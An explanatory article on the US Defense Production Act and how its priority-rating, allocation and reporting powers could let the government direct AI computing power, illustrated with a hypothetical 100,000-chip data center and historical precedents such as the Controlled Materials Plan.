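# The Defense Production Act and US Government Powers to Direct or Seize AI Computing Power

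## The Defense Production Act and the computing power behind AI

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It allows the government to require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, divide scarce goods among users, pay for new production capacity and demand information. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War, and presidents have since applied it to goods ranging from missiles to baby formula. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to demand reports from developers of artificial intelligence, and in 2026 officials threatened to use it against one developer, Anthropic.

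Whether such powers could give the government control of AI depends a good deal on computing power, which AI models need.

### Compute and who holds it

In AI, "compute" means the chips, data centers and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Most of the chips are graphics processors or similar accelerators, which do the many multiplications inside a neural network. To train a large model, a developer runs many thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Answering users' requests also takes chips, and can take more than training if the developer has many customers.

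Several companies usually have a stake in the same machines. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle buy them in bulk and install them in data centers that they own or rent. AI developers then lease the capacity, often for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on leased machines, while Google and Meta own much of what they use.

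Compute is easier for a government to target than the other ingredients of AI. Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and the few thousand people who know how to build a model can resign. A large cluster of chips stays in one place, uses as much electricity as a town, and has an identifiable owner. Controlling compute gives a government strong power to stop or slow AI work, but less power to produce it. A developer that loses its compute cannot train its next model and can serve the current one only on whatever capacity it has left. A government that obtained the chips without the weights or the staff would have a large general-purpose computer but no frontier model to run on it.

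A hypothetical data center in the United States with 100,000 AI chips can serve as a test case for each legal power. A cloud company owns the building and the chips and leases all the capacity to a single AI developer, which keeps its model weights on the machines. Companies have built clusters of this size since 2024. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, the chips alone cost $3.5 billion. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the site draws 150 megawatts. It provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day.

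The lease matters legally because the cloud company and the developer control different things that a government might want. The cloud company can supply computing time, but an order for it would displace the developer. The developer can supply the use of its model, which the cloud company has no right to offer.

### From seven titles to three

The Truman administration wanted the Act to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and it became law on September 8, 1950. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) put most of the controls of a war economy into a single statute of seven titles, four of which ended within three years.

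| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | Live, with an expiry date |
| II | Requisition of property, and from July 1951 condemnation | Ended June 30, 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | Live, with an expiry date |
| IV | Price and wage stabilization | Ended April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Ended April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Consumer credit ended June 30, 1952; real estate credit June 30, 1953 |
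| VII | General provisions | Live, mostly with an expiry date |

Title II of the Defense Production Act once let the government requisition private property, which meant taking ownership, possession or use of it and paying the owner. Congress let that power expire in 1953 and formally repealed Title II in 2009. The Act therefore no longer authorizes the government to seize an AI company or its computing power, though a few other statutes still allow it to take possession of private plants.

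Title I is the most coercive remaining part of the act. Section 101 gives the president two powers. The first is to require a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts and, to secure that priority, to require any person "capable of their performance" to accept such contracts. A contract or order with this government priority rating is called a rated order. The second power is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding how users share them. On a plain reading, chips are materials, computing time is a service and a data center is a facility, so the wording seems to cover the whole example cluster.

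The same title limits these powers. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so the president could not use it to draft the developer's engineers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. Under section 104, Congress must authorize any wage or price controls by joint resolution.

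Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to help companies expand the supply of something the government considers essential to defense. According to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, eligible businesses include some in Canada, Britain and Australia as well as the United States, and the Department of Defense administers most of the assistance.

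Title VII contains a mix of provisions. Section 705 gives the president power to obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena, and to inspect their records and premises. Section 708 provides for voluntary agreements, in which competing companies cooperate under government sponsorship and gain a defense against antitrust claims. Section 721 is the legal basis for a separate interagency committee's reviews of foreign investment in American companies. The title also contains the act's definitions and expiry date.

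### What counts as national defense

Title I orders must promote "the national defense" and Title III money must serve it, so the definition of that phrase limits both. The 1950 version covered "the operations and activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission", and any other department directly or indirectly concerned with national defense. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists three later expansions. In 1994 Congress added emergency preparedness, as defined in the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law. In 2003 it added the protection and restoration of infrastructure. In 2009 it added homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations.

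Section 702 of the Act now defines "national defense" by listing kinds of programs. The list covers producing or building things for military or energy purposes, helping other countries with their militaries or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiles, space, and activities directly related to any of these. Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act also counts, as does protecting or restoring critical infrastructure.

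This list covers programs and activities, not products, so nobody would have to show that an AI chip is a weapon. The government would have to connect its order for the chip to a listed kind of program, and section 101 lets the president judge what is "necessary or appropriate" to promote national defense. An order for time on the example cluster to train a military model would easily qualify, and an order for work on defending power grids against hackers probably would too. An order whose real purpose was to slow a developer down, or to bring AI under state direction for its own sake, would be harder to connect to a listed program. The government would have to present it as homeland security or infrastructure protection, and a company that sued would presumably challenge that label first.

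Presidents of both parties have interpreted the definition broadly. President Biden used Title III for clean energy technology. President Trump determined in April 2026 that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October he made a similar finding about shortfalls in energy production, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the law has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A bill in the current Congress would add housing to the definition.

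Grabow seems right about the trend, but the record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. The clean energy and natural gas cases both relied on Title III, under which the government offers money to companies that mostly want it. Subsidized companies have little reason to ask a court whether natural gas really counts as national defense, but a cloud company ordered to displace its largest customer might sue because it could lose several billion dollars.

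### Who exercises the powers

The Act gives nearly all of its powers to the President, who seldom uses them in person. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in March 2012, delegates most of them to the heads of departments. The order divides authority over priorities and allocations by type of resource. The Department of Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for all forms of energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transportation, Defense for water, and Commerce for all other materials, services and facilities.

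That division does not list computing separately, so chips, servers and cloud time fall to Commerce, which covers everything not assigned to another department. Energy covers the electricity that runs the example cluster.

The order separates the choice of programs from the control of resources. Before officials use the priority power for a program, someone must determine in writing that it is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. The secretary of defense does this for military programs, the secretary of energy for energy programs, and the secretary of homeland security for most of the rest. In the example, the defense secretary could approve a military AI program, and a rated order for computing time would then go to the cloud company under Commerce's regulations. Those regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are the ones agencies use most often. Section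 101 requires each department with delegated power to issue such rules through the ordinary public rulemaking process and to review them every year.

A rated order for compute would therefore need no announcement from the White House. A program determination could already be in place, and the rating could arrive as part of an ordinary purchase. Subsidies and purchase commitments under section 303 of Title III ordinarily require a presidential determination, a formal written finding that the statutory conditions exist, and the president cannot delegate this task. For loans and loan guarantees, the head of a department may make the finding, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The president may delegate the power to sponsor voluntary agreements only to Senate-confirmed officials.

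### An expiry date of December 11, 2026

The Act has always had a sunset clause, which ends most of its powers on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 53 renewals between 1950 and February 2026. Recent renewals have been short. The 2019 renewal ran for six years, until September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and most of the Act lapsed for about six weeks. It had lapsed at least once before in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

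Congress ended the Act's 2025 lapse with a stopgap funding law that took effect on November 12, according to the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs, and Extensions* (2025). That law extended the Act to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization law extended it to September 30, 2026.

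Congress most recently extended the Act in another stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which President Trump signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Section 2004 changed the date in the Act's sunset clause from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026).

Federal funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had passed neither the annual spending bills nor another stopgap. Senators expected a stopgap lasting into February or March, but it would not automatically renew the Act. In September Congress put the Act's extension in a separate division from the appropriations, so a new funding law without a similar provision would keep the government open but let the Act expire. A pending House bill would amend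 the Act and extend it to 2031.

Four sections have no expiry date:

- section 104, with its bar on wage and price controls;
- section 707, which shields a company from liability for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act;
- section 708, on voluntary agreements;
- section 721, on foreign investment.

Under a 1975 law, the president also keeps the authority in section 101(c) to order priorities and allocations that maximize domestic energy supplies, even if the rest of the Act expires. That could affect a data center's power supply, but it gives no general authority over chips. Section 705, which lets the government demand information, applies by its own wording while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but it is not on the list of exempt sections. A company that received a demand during a lapse could therefore argue that the power had ended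 with the rest of Title VII, and the government could point to the two extra years.

Existing orders survive a lapse in the Act. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains what the 2025 expiry means for contractors. Under section 717(c), the expiry does not affect the performance of contracts the government had already made under the Act. Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, or add a rating to an unrated one, until Congress renews the Act. The firm thinks they can arguably still place new rated orders under a broad purchasing contract that already had a rating. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, so a large amount of work continues during a lapse. Under section 706, the government can also still sue or prosecute over violations from before the expiry date.

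If the Act expires on December 11 with a rated contract already in place for a tenth of the example cluster, the cloud company must keep supplying those 240,000 chip-hours a day. Section 707 still protects it if the developer claims damages for the lost capacity. But the government can no longer rate a new contract for the other nine tenths.

### A scale of control

These powers differ in how much control they take from the companies that own and use compute. The scale below runs from the least intrusive to the most, and a government could begin at any point on it. The Act supports the steps from reporting to allocation. It also supports some form of compelled contract, though how far the government may dictate the terms is disputed. Taking possession requires another statute.

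1. Report: the cloud company or the developer must tell the government what the cluster contains or what runs on it, and otherwise carries on as before.
2. Finance: the government lends, pays or promises to buy, so that a company builds capacity it would not have built alone.
3. Prioritize: the government's order goes to the front of the queue, and the developer waits for the chip-hours that remain.
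4. Allocate: officials decide how much of the cluster's computing time each user receives, whether or not the government is one of the users.
5. Compel a contract: a company must accept the government as a customer, whether or not it wants the customer or the terms.
6. Take possession: the government runs the site, or directs the people who run it, while the cloud company keeps the title.
7. Own: the government acquires the chips, the building or a stake in the company, either by agreement or by a taking for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation.

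## Priority orders that put government purchases first

Under a rated order, the government, or a company working for it, buys something that the supplier sells and receives it before customers who may have ordered months earlier. The supplier keeps its plant and charges roughly its usual price. Its other customers keep their contracts but may wait longer. Unlike a rated order, an allocation does not have to involve a government purchase.

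### Hundreds of thousands of ratings a year

*Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that agencies placed 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year. The Department of Defense placed 2.1 million. The Department of Energy placed 412,204, all but four of which came from its nuclear weapons agency, for missile programs. Homeland Security placed 1,536, nearly half of them for supplies needed after hurricanes, wildfires and other natural disasters. Health and Human Services placed 82, and Commerce placed 13.

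The Pentagon's figure is a rough estimate. The Pentagon rates all its procurement contracts, so officials counted prime contracts, which leaves out the ratings that contractors passed to their suppliers. The totals also don't show how often a rating delayed other customers. Officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency that coordinates use of the Act, told GAO that agencies cannot see whether a company had to reschedule unrated orders. Rated orders presumably rarely caused delays for a missile part with no civilian buyers. They would be more likely to do so for AI chips, since most of the customers are commercial.

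H.R. 7688, the pending House bill to renew the Act, might curb this routine use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit may restrict the president less than it seems, because a president can declare a national emergency alone and dozens of such declarations are in force at any time.

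### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in 15 CFR part 700. Officials can rate an order only to support an approved program. In March 2025, GAO counted 50 approved programs across all the departments' systems, including programs for weapons, military building supplies and the national stockpile of medical goods. A rated order must include the rating, a required delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is rated. In the rating DO-A7, for example, "DO" is the priority level and "A7" is the Pentagon's program for electronic and communications equipment. Officials may not use a rating to get goods sooner or in larger quantities than national defense requires.

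Rated orders have two priority levels, DO and DX. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*, part of the government's general purchasing rules, all DO orders rank equally and come before unrated orders. All DX orders rank equally and come before both DO and unrated orders. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a program for DX ratings. The short list of approved programs has included the Trident submarine-launched missile.

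The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets up procedures for that department to place rated orders for energy. Until now, only the Department of Energy had that authority, so a second department could soon place rated orders that affect a data center's power supply.

An existing order can also gain a priority rating or go from DO to DX. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*, the supplier must apply the new preference from the day it receives the change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Health and Human Services added a rating to an existing order for respirator masks. An agency with an unrated cloud contract could likewise add a rating to move ahead of the provider's commercial customers.

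**Accepting or refusing.** A supplier must accept a rated order unless the rules give it a ground to refuse. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, which reproduces the Commerce rule, also bars the supplier from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or setting different terms. The supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment. The government therefore pays about what other customers pay, and they cannot outbid it.

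A supplier may not refuse a rated order because it is sold out if the earlier orders are unrated or have a lower rating. It must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet, or one that would interfere with an earlier order of equal or higher rating, and then offer the earliest date it can meet. The Transportation Department's parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations gives an example of two orders with the same rating that arrive on the same day. If the supplier cannot fill both, it must accept the one due on December 15 before the one due on December 31.

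A supplier may also refuse an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that period, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. A technology company that built a cluster to train its own models and has never rented it out could therefore refuse an order for computing time. If it had rented out a fifth of the cluster's capacity last year, it would have to accept rated orders for up to that much.

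Suppliers must accept or reject rated orders quickly. GE Aerospace's supplier terms, *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), allow 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and require written reasons for a refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* requires urgent emergency-preparedness orders to state the buyer's time limit for a reply, which can be a matter of hours.

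A supplier that accepts a priority-rated order must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* rule requires it to change other customers' deliveries only when it cannot otherwise deliver on time. In that case, it must divert even finished goods that are waiting to go to a customer with an unrated order. When two accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

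**Passing the rating down.** A supplier with a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), this continues "throughout the entire supply chain". A private firm several steps away from the government can therefore place orders that displace its competitors' orders. But the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, told GAO that ratings had failed to reach lower-level suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on.

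**Penalties.** Section 103 of the Act makes a willful violation a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set that fine in 1950, and in November 2024 FEMA proposed raising it to $100,000. The general federal sentencing statute already allows a fine of up to $200,000 for an organization convicted of a misdemeanor of this grade, or twice the gain or loss from the offense. Even $200,000 is small compared with an order for 10,000 AI chips, which would cost $350 million at $35,000 each. The threat of prison for executives and the risk of an injunction probably matter more. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), by the American chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology, warns that a court could order a supplier to stop all other work until it has completed its rated orders.

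### A chip maker with nothing left to sell

Suppose an American chip designer expects 100,000 AI chips from its manufacturers this quarter. It has sold all of them to three cloud companies under unrated contracts. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 10,000 chips and a DX order for 5,000, both due by the end of the quarter. The designer must accept both orders because it sells these chips and can deliver them on time by delaying other customers.

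| Customer | Chips before the rated orders | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| DX order | 0 | 5,000 |
| DO order | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cloud company A | 60,000 | 51,000 |
| Cloud company B | 25,000 | 21,250 |
| Cloud company C | 15,000 | 12,750 |

The table assumes that the designer spreads the shortfall in proportion to each customer's order. Commerce's rules do not specify which unrated customers a supplier should delay. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state laws on sales, requires a division that is "fair and reasonable". The government pays $525 million at $35,000 a chip, and the designer earns about what it would have earned without the government's order. The delay hurts the cloud companies and the AI developers who had planned to rent the missing 15,000 chips. The cloud companies' orders remain valid, but they wait until the next quarter for those chips, or longer if more rated orders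 arrive.

In this version the DX rating gives no advantage over the DO rating, because the designer can fill both orders. The rating would matter if both orders were due within two weeks and only 12,000 chips would be ready by then. The DX order would get its 5,000 chips on time, and the DO order would get 7,000 and wait for the other 3,000. The designer would have to notify the agency of the delay at once and give a new date. The cloud companies would get no chips in those two weeks.

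The designer must also rate its orders to suppliers, but US law does not require a TSMC factory in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea to prioritize those orders. GE Aerospace tells its suppliers that the rating system does not apply to international suppliers. The Pentagon has arrangements with several allied governments that encourage their companies to give priority voluntarily. The Act does apply to TSMC's factory in Arizona, though chips made there may still need packaging abroad.

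This gap matters less for an order of 15,000 chips, because the designer already has 100,000 on the way and can fill the rated orders by redirecting some of them. But if the government wanted 150,000 chips in the quarter, no rating could make the foreign factories produce the other 50,000. A priority order is much better at redirecting existing supply to the government than at creating new supply, at least while most of the manufacturing is abroad.

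### Broken contracts and informal pressure

If the three cloud companies sued the designer for late delivery, the designer could use section 707 of the Act as a defense. Section 707 protects against damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The defense only covers delays that the order caused. If the designer held back 20,000 chips when the rated orders took 15,000, section 707 would not protect it from claims over the other 5,000.

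Section 707 makes complying with a doubtful order much safer than refusing it, because a supplier that complies is protected from its customers' claims and one that refuses risks prosecution. The customers who bear the loss would have the strongest reason to challenge the order, but they did not receive it. However, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that section 707 provides immunity, not indemnity. It can defeat a claim against the supplier, but it does not make the government reimburse the supplier's costs.

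Officials often prefer a phone call to a formal order, and one appeals court has extended the protection from liability to such informal requests. Eastern Air Lines had ordered nearly 100 passenger jets from the Douglas Aircraft Company, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. About 90 arrived late, by an average of roughly 80 days. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas argued that military production for the Vietnam War had caused many of the delays. The government had often asked for priority informally, without putting a formal rating on every order.

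In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that both the sales contracts and section 707 could excuse a manufacturer for delays caused by cooperating with the government's informal priority policy. The court reasoned that it made little sense to penalize the company for cooperating, since the government could have imposed formal priorities if it had refused.

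For AI, this means a cloud company might be able to give a developer's computing capacity to the government after a call from the Pentagon and still defeat the developer's claim for damages. The precedent binds federal courts in Texas, where companies have built some of the largest AI data centers, but not courts in much of the country. The case also involved a known wartime policy that the government clearly had formal power to enforce. Section 707 refers to a "rule, regulation, or order", and a court today might read those words more strictly, so a careful company would ask for the rating in writing.

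### Computing time as a service

The government could also order time on chips that are already running. The priority power in section 101 applies to "contracts or orders" and is not limited to goods. The Act's definition of services includes work needed for national defense programs, and Commerce's rules count a service as an item that a buyer can order. If the Pentagon does rate all its procurement contracts, its existing cloud contracts already have ratings.

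*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator research group, proposes that the government build its own cloud. Dodge thinks the government could use Title I to buy scarce graphics processors ahead of private customers. The legal argument relies on a 2003 change that added critical infrastructure to the Act's definition of national defense. The government counts information technology, including cloud computing, among 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Senate committee behind the 2003 change also relied partly on the findings of a federal commission that had listed computing equipment, software and processes as part of the infrastructure to protect.

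This argument works well for chips that would replace vulnerable systems or support defense programs. It is weaker for a public cloud meant mainly to increase competition or help academic researchers, because those goals are only loosely related to protecting or restoring infrastructure. To address this, Dodge suggests that the president cite the risk of cyberattacks on private cloud providers.

There is also disagreement about what the president must find before using Title I. Dodge and the Congressional Research Service both treat a finding that the material is scarce and essential as a requirement, but section 101(b) requires it only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The narrower reading fits practice better, because the Pentagon could hardly rate every procurement contract if each one needed a finding of scarcity. A modest order for chips or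 computing time would probably not need that finding either, although an order for most of the chips produced in a quarter might.

In the example cluster, suppose the Pentagon places a DO order with the cloud company for a tenth of the capacity, or 240,000 chip-hours a day, over 90 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would pay $54 million. Buying 10,000 chips would cost $350 million, and the Pentagon would also need a building and power for them. The cloud company sells this service, so it must accept the order even though the developer has leased the whole cluster. The developer would have to shrink its training run to 90,000 chips or take capacity away from its users.

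The cloud company's best objection would be that it has already delivered what the developer leased. A rated order can delay a future delivery, but it cannot take back goods a customer already has. If the developer has leased particular machines and has exclusive possession of them, the company could argue that it delivered them on the first day of the lease and has nothing left to supply. If the contract is instead for computing time, the company delivers hour by hour and has not yet delivered next month's hours. No court seems to have decided this point for computing, and the answer might depend on the wording of each lease.

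Ratings could also give one private company priority over another. An AI developer with a rated contract to run a model for the military would have to use the rating when it ordered computing time for that work. Its order could then displace a rival developer at the same cloud company, but only by the amount that the military work required. The developer would probably need specific approval to use the rating to buy chips for its own data center, because Commerce's rules restrict the use of ratings for production equipment and plant expansion.

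A priority rating moves an order ahead only of orders with a lower rating or none, so ratings would stop helping if many buyers used them at once for the same product. During the pandemic, more than 10 companies with priority ratings tried to buy meltblown fabric, a scarce material used in respirator masks, at the same time. Health and Human Services, the Pentagon, FEMA, Commerce and other agencies had to start meeting to discuss how further ratings would affect suppliers. The same could happen with AI chips if every defense contractor needed them in the same quarter.

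## Allocation of scarce computing power by government order

When there are too many rated orders for the same product, officials can stop ranking the orders and allocate the supply, deciding who gets it and on what conditions. For example, they could reserve part of a cloud company's capacity for military contractors or move computing time from one AI developer to another.

### What the president must find

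Section 101(a) gives the president very broad power to allocate resources "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he or she judges necessary or appropriate for national defense. The wording is almost the same as in the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which Congress passed to let the government run a wartime economy.

The main limit is section 101(b), which requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without "appreciable hardship" in that market.

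The hardship finding concerns what would happen if the government met its needs without controlling the whole market, for instance by placing rated orders. If the military needed 1% of the supply, rated orders would probably cause little hardship, and the president could not honestly make the finding. If the military needed 40%, rated orders would leave some civilian buyers with nothing, and the government would have a good case for deciding how to divide the rest among all civilian buyers.

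The Act does not define "general distribution", so an order to only one or two suppliers may not need either finding.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Commerce's rules on allocation are narrower than the Act. Under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the current online text of those rules, Commerce may allocate only when rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. Commerce must first write a plan that describes the shortage, identifies the suppliers, sets the quantities and dates, and evaluates the effect on the civilian market. If the order would control the general distribution of a material, the secretary of commerce must make the two findings in writing and the president must approve them.

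Commerce can then issue three types of order:

- A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet.
- A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as cutting production or diverting a facility to another purpose.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity that someone may use for a specific defense purpose.

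In the example cluster, a set-aside could reserve 20,000 chips for the Pentagon's contractors. A directive could require the cloud company to switch those chips from commercial training to military work. An allotment could limit one contractor to 50 million chip-hours a year for a particular program.

A directive is the type of allocation order closest to an order to halt AI training, because it can prohibit the use of selected facilities. But Commerce's allocation plan has to identify a supply problem and a defense program that the order would support. If officials stopped a training run because they considered the model dangerous, they would free up chips that no defense program had requested, and the developer could challenge the order on that ground.

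A company can refuse a rated order on several grounds, but it must accept every allocation order. If it cannot comply fully, it must notify Commerce at once and comply as far as it can. Commerce can send the order to a named company or apply it to a class of companies by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A single notice could therefore bind every American cloud company with more than, for example, 10,000 AI chips.

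The rules also require Commerce to spread the burden equitably among suppliers and forbid it to make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Commerce may not ration goods or services at the retail level, so it could not limit how many questions a household asks a chatbot, though it could reduce the computing capacity available to run it. These protections are in Commerce's rules, not the Act, so Commerce could weaken them through a new rulemaking.

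### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government has twice allocated materials on a very large scale, both times through the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminum. In the Second World War, the War Production Board, which directed American industry, first relied on priority ratings. Military buyers gave high ratings to more orders than the mills could fill, and when the board created higher ratings, the buyers overused those too. The board published the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. It took partial effect on April 1, 1943 and full effect on July 1, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

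Every quarter, the board divided the expected supply of metal among 14 "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy departments, the Maritime Commission, the office that sent supplies to allies, and an Office of Civilian Supply, which represented ordinary buyers. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* provided for central accounts to keep agencies from overdrawing their allotments. Each agency divided its metal among its contractors, who passed some of their allotments to subcontractors. For example, if the Navy gave a shipyard 30,000 tons of steel and the shipyard passed 5,000 tons to a boiler maker, the shipyard had 25,000 left. Under the old system, buyers could issue any number of ratings for the same ton of steel.

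The board gave allotments directly to the manufacturers of many everyday products. Its list of these products became very detailed. In 1945 it included wooden desks with steel nails, because nails were a controlled material, but not desks with only screws, because screws were a separate product on the list.

American mills made almost 89 million tons of raw steel in 1943, and munitions output that year came close to $60 billion. Several historians have probably given the plan too much of the credit, since output had been rising steeply well before July. The plan did not replace the other controls. The Manhattan Project used ratings, metal allotments and overriding directives together, according to *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's official history.

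In the Korean War, officials tried milder controls first. The National Production Authority, a new agency within the Commerce Department, cut the copper available for non-defense uses by 15% for January and February 1951 and by 20% for March (Time, 1950). It also cut civilian use of zinc by 20% and nickel by 35% for the quarter. Carmakers expected to build 10% fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators. In *Red gold*, a history of copper in the Korean War, Dorn (2024) concludes that these early measures quickly proved inadequate and all but forced planners to adopt a new Controlled Materials Plan, which began in mid-1951.

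The new plan had rules even for small users. A research laboratory could certify its own need for up to five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of alloy steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel a quarter, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951). According to 1952 trade notes on the website of STERC, a resource center for the metal-finishing industry, buyers could count a late copper shipment against the quarter in which it was due, and some manufacturers needed permission to use copper they already had in stock on top of their quarterly allotment.

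A similar plan for compute would be easier in one way, because a few cloud companies own most of the chips and already meter their customers' use, whereas officials in 1951 had to track thousands of metalworking firms. But a chip-hour is a worse unit for allotment than a ton of copper, because an hour on a new chip can be worth several hours on an old one. A large training run also needs thousands of well-connected chips at the same time, so the same number of hours spread across 50 sites might be useless for it.

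### Rare use since the Korean War

Allocation then almost disappeared, probably because priority ratings were usually enough. GAO later reported that defense contractors suffered less than other companies during the shortages of 1973 and early 1974, the worst since the Korean War, because they had these ratings. It recommended that Congress consider extending both priorities and allocations to vital programs outside defense, such as energy development.

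Baker (2021) wrote in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the government appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate airliners for a reserve fleet that the military can call on in an emergency.

That account leaves out a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump made the section 101(b) findings for medical resources, including ventilators and protective equipment. In April FEMA used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, keep them for sale in the United States or buy them through a rated order. FEMA extended the restrictions into 2021. This is a narrow precedent, because FEMA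 kept the goods in the country but mostly let sellers choose their American customers.

The government also used section 102, the Act's ban on hoarding, in March 2020. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it to resell above the prevailing market price. The Department of Health and Human Services designated respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies. If the government designated AI chips, a cloud company with 20,000 unused chips in a warehouse might have to show that it would soon have the buildings and electricity to run them.

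### Baker's argument for a broad power and a cautious government

Baker, a law professor and former judge, calls the allocation language "broad, if not breathtaking" and thinks the Act covers AI. He suggests that as companies turn to specialized chips, the government might allocate general-purpose chip capacity to ensure that national security users have enough. It might also claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis.

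But Baker thinks the government might do better to save allocation for an emergency, such as a war or a rival country's sudden breakthrough in AI. Nobody has tested what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean in a modern economy, and the wording is so broad that presidents may hesitate to rely on it. He also expects lawsuits if the government uses the Act in new ways on AI companies. The companies could argue that an order does not serve national defense, breaks the Act or its regulations, violates the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or relies on a power that has lapsed through disuse.

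Baker also questions whether an allocation order could override health and safety laws, because Congress usually states such an exception expressly. The question could matter if an order required a data center to run gas generators beyond the limits in its air permit.

Baker argues that the government should seek the Justice Department's opinion and Congress should clarify the allocation power before a crisis. He notes that the Biden administration got much of what it wanted on vaccines through consultation and priority contracts, which he calls "soft" allocation. Officials would probably try the same approach first for compute.

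The challenge based on the power's disuse looks like the weakest on Baker's list. FEMA used the power in 2020, Congress keeps renewing it, and officials once read almost the same wording very broadly to run the Controlled Materials Plan. A court would probably take a claim that Commerce had broken its own rules more seriously, especially if Commerce had singled out one company.

### How compute fits the Act's definitions

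The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) added definitions of materials, services and facilities to Commerce's rules that closely follow the Act's. Chips are clearly materials, because the definition includes components and products. A data center is clearly a facility, because that term covers all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes. The term also covers services relating to the use of a building.

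It is less clear that the Act covers computing time. Its definition of services includes "any effort" needed for the use of an industrial resource or for a national defense program. A cloud company could argue that "effort" means human work and that it only rents out machines. This argument would probably fail, because the definition is not exhaustive and the company's staff keep the machines running. Computing time might also count as a service relating to the use of the data center.

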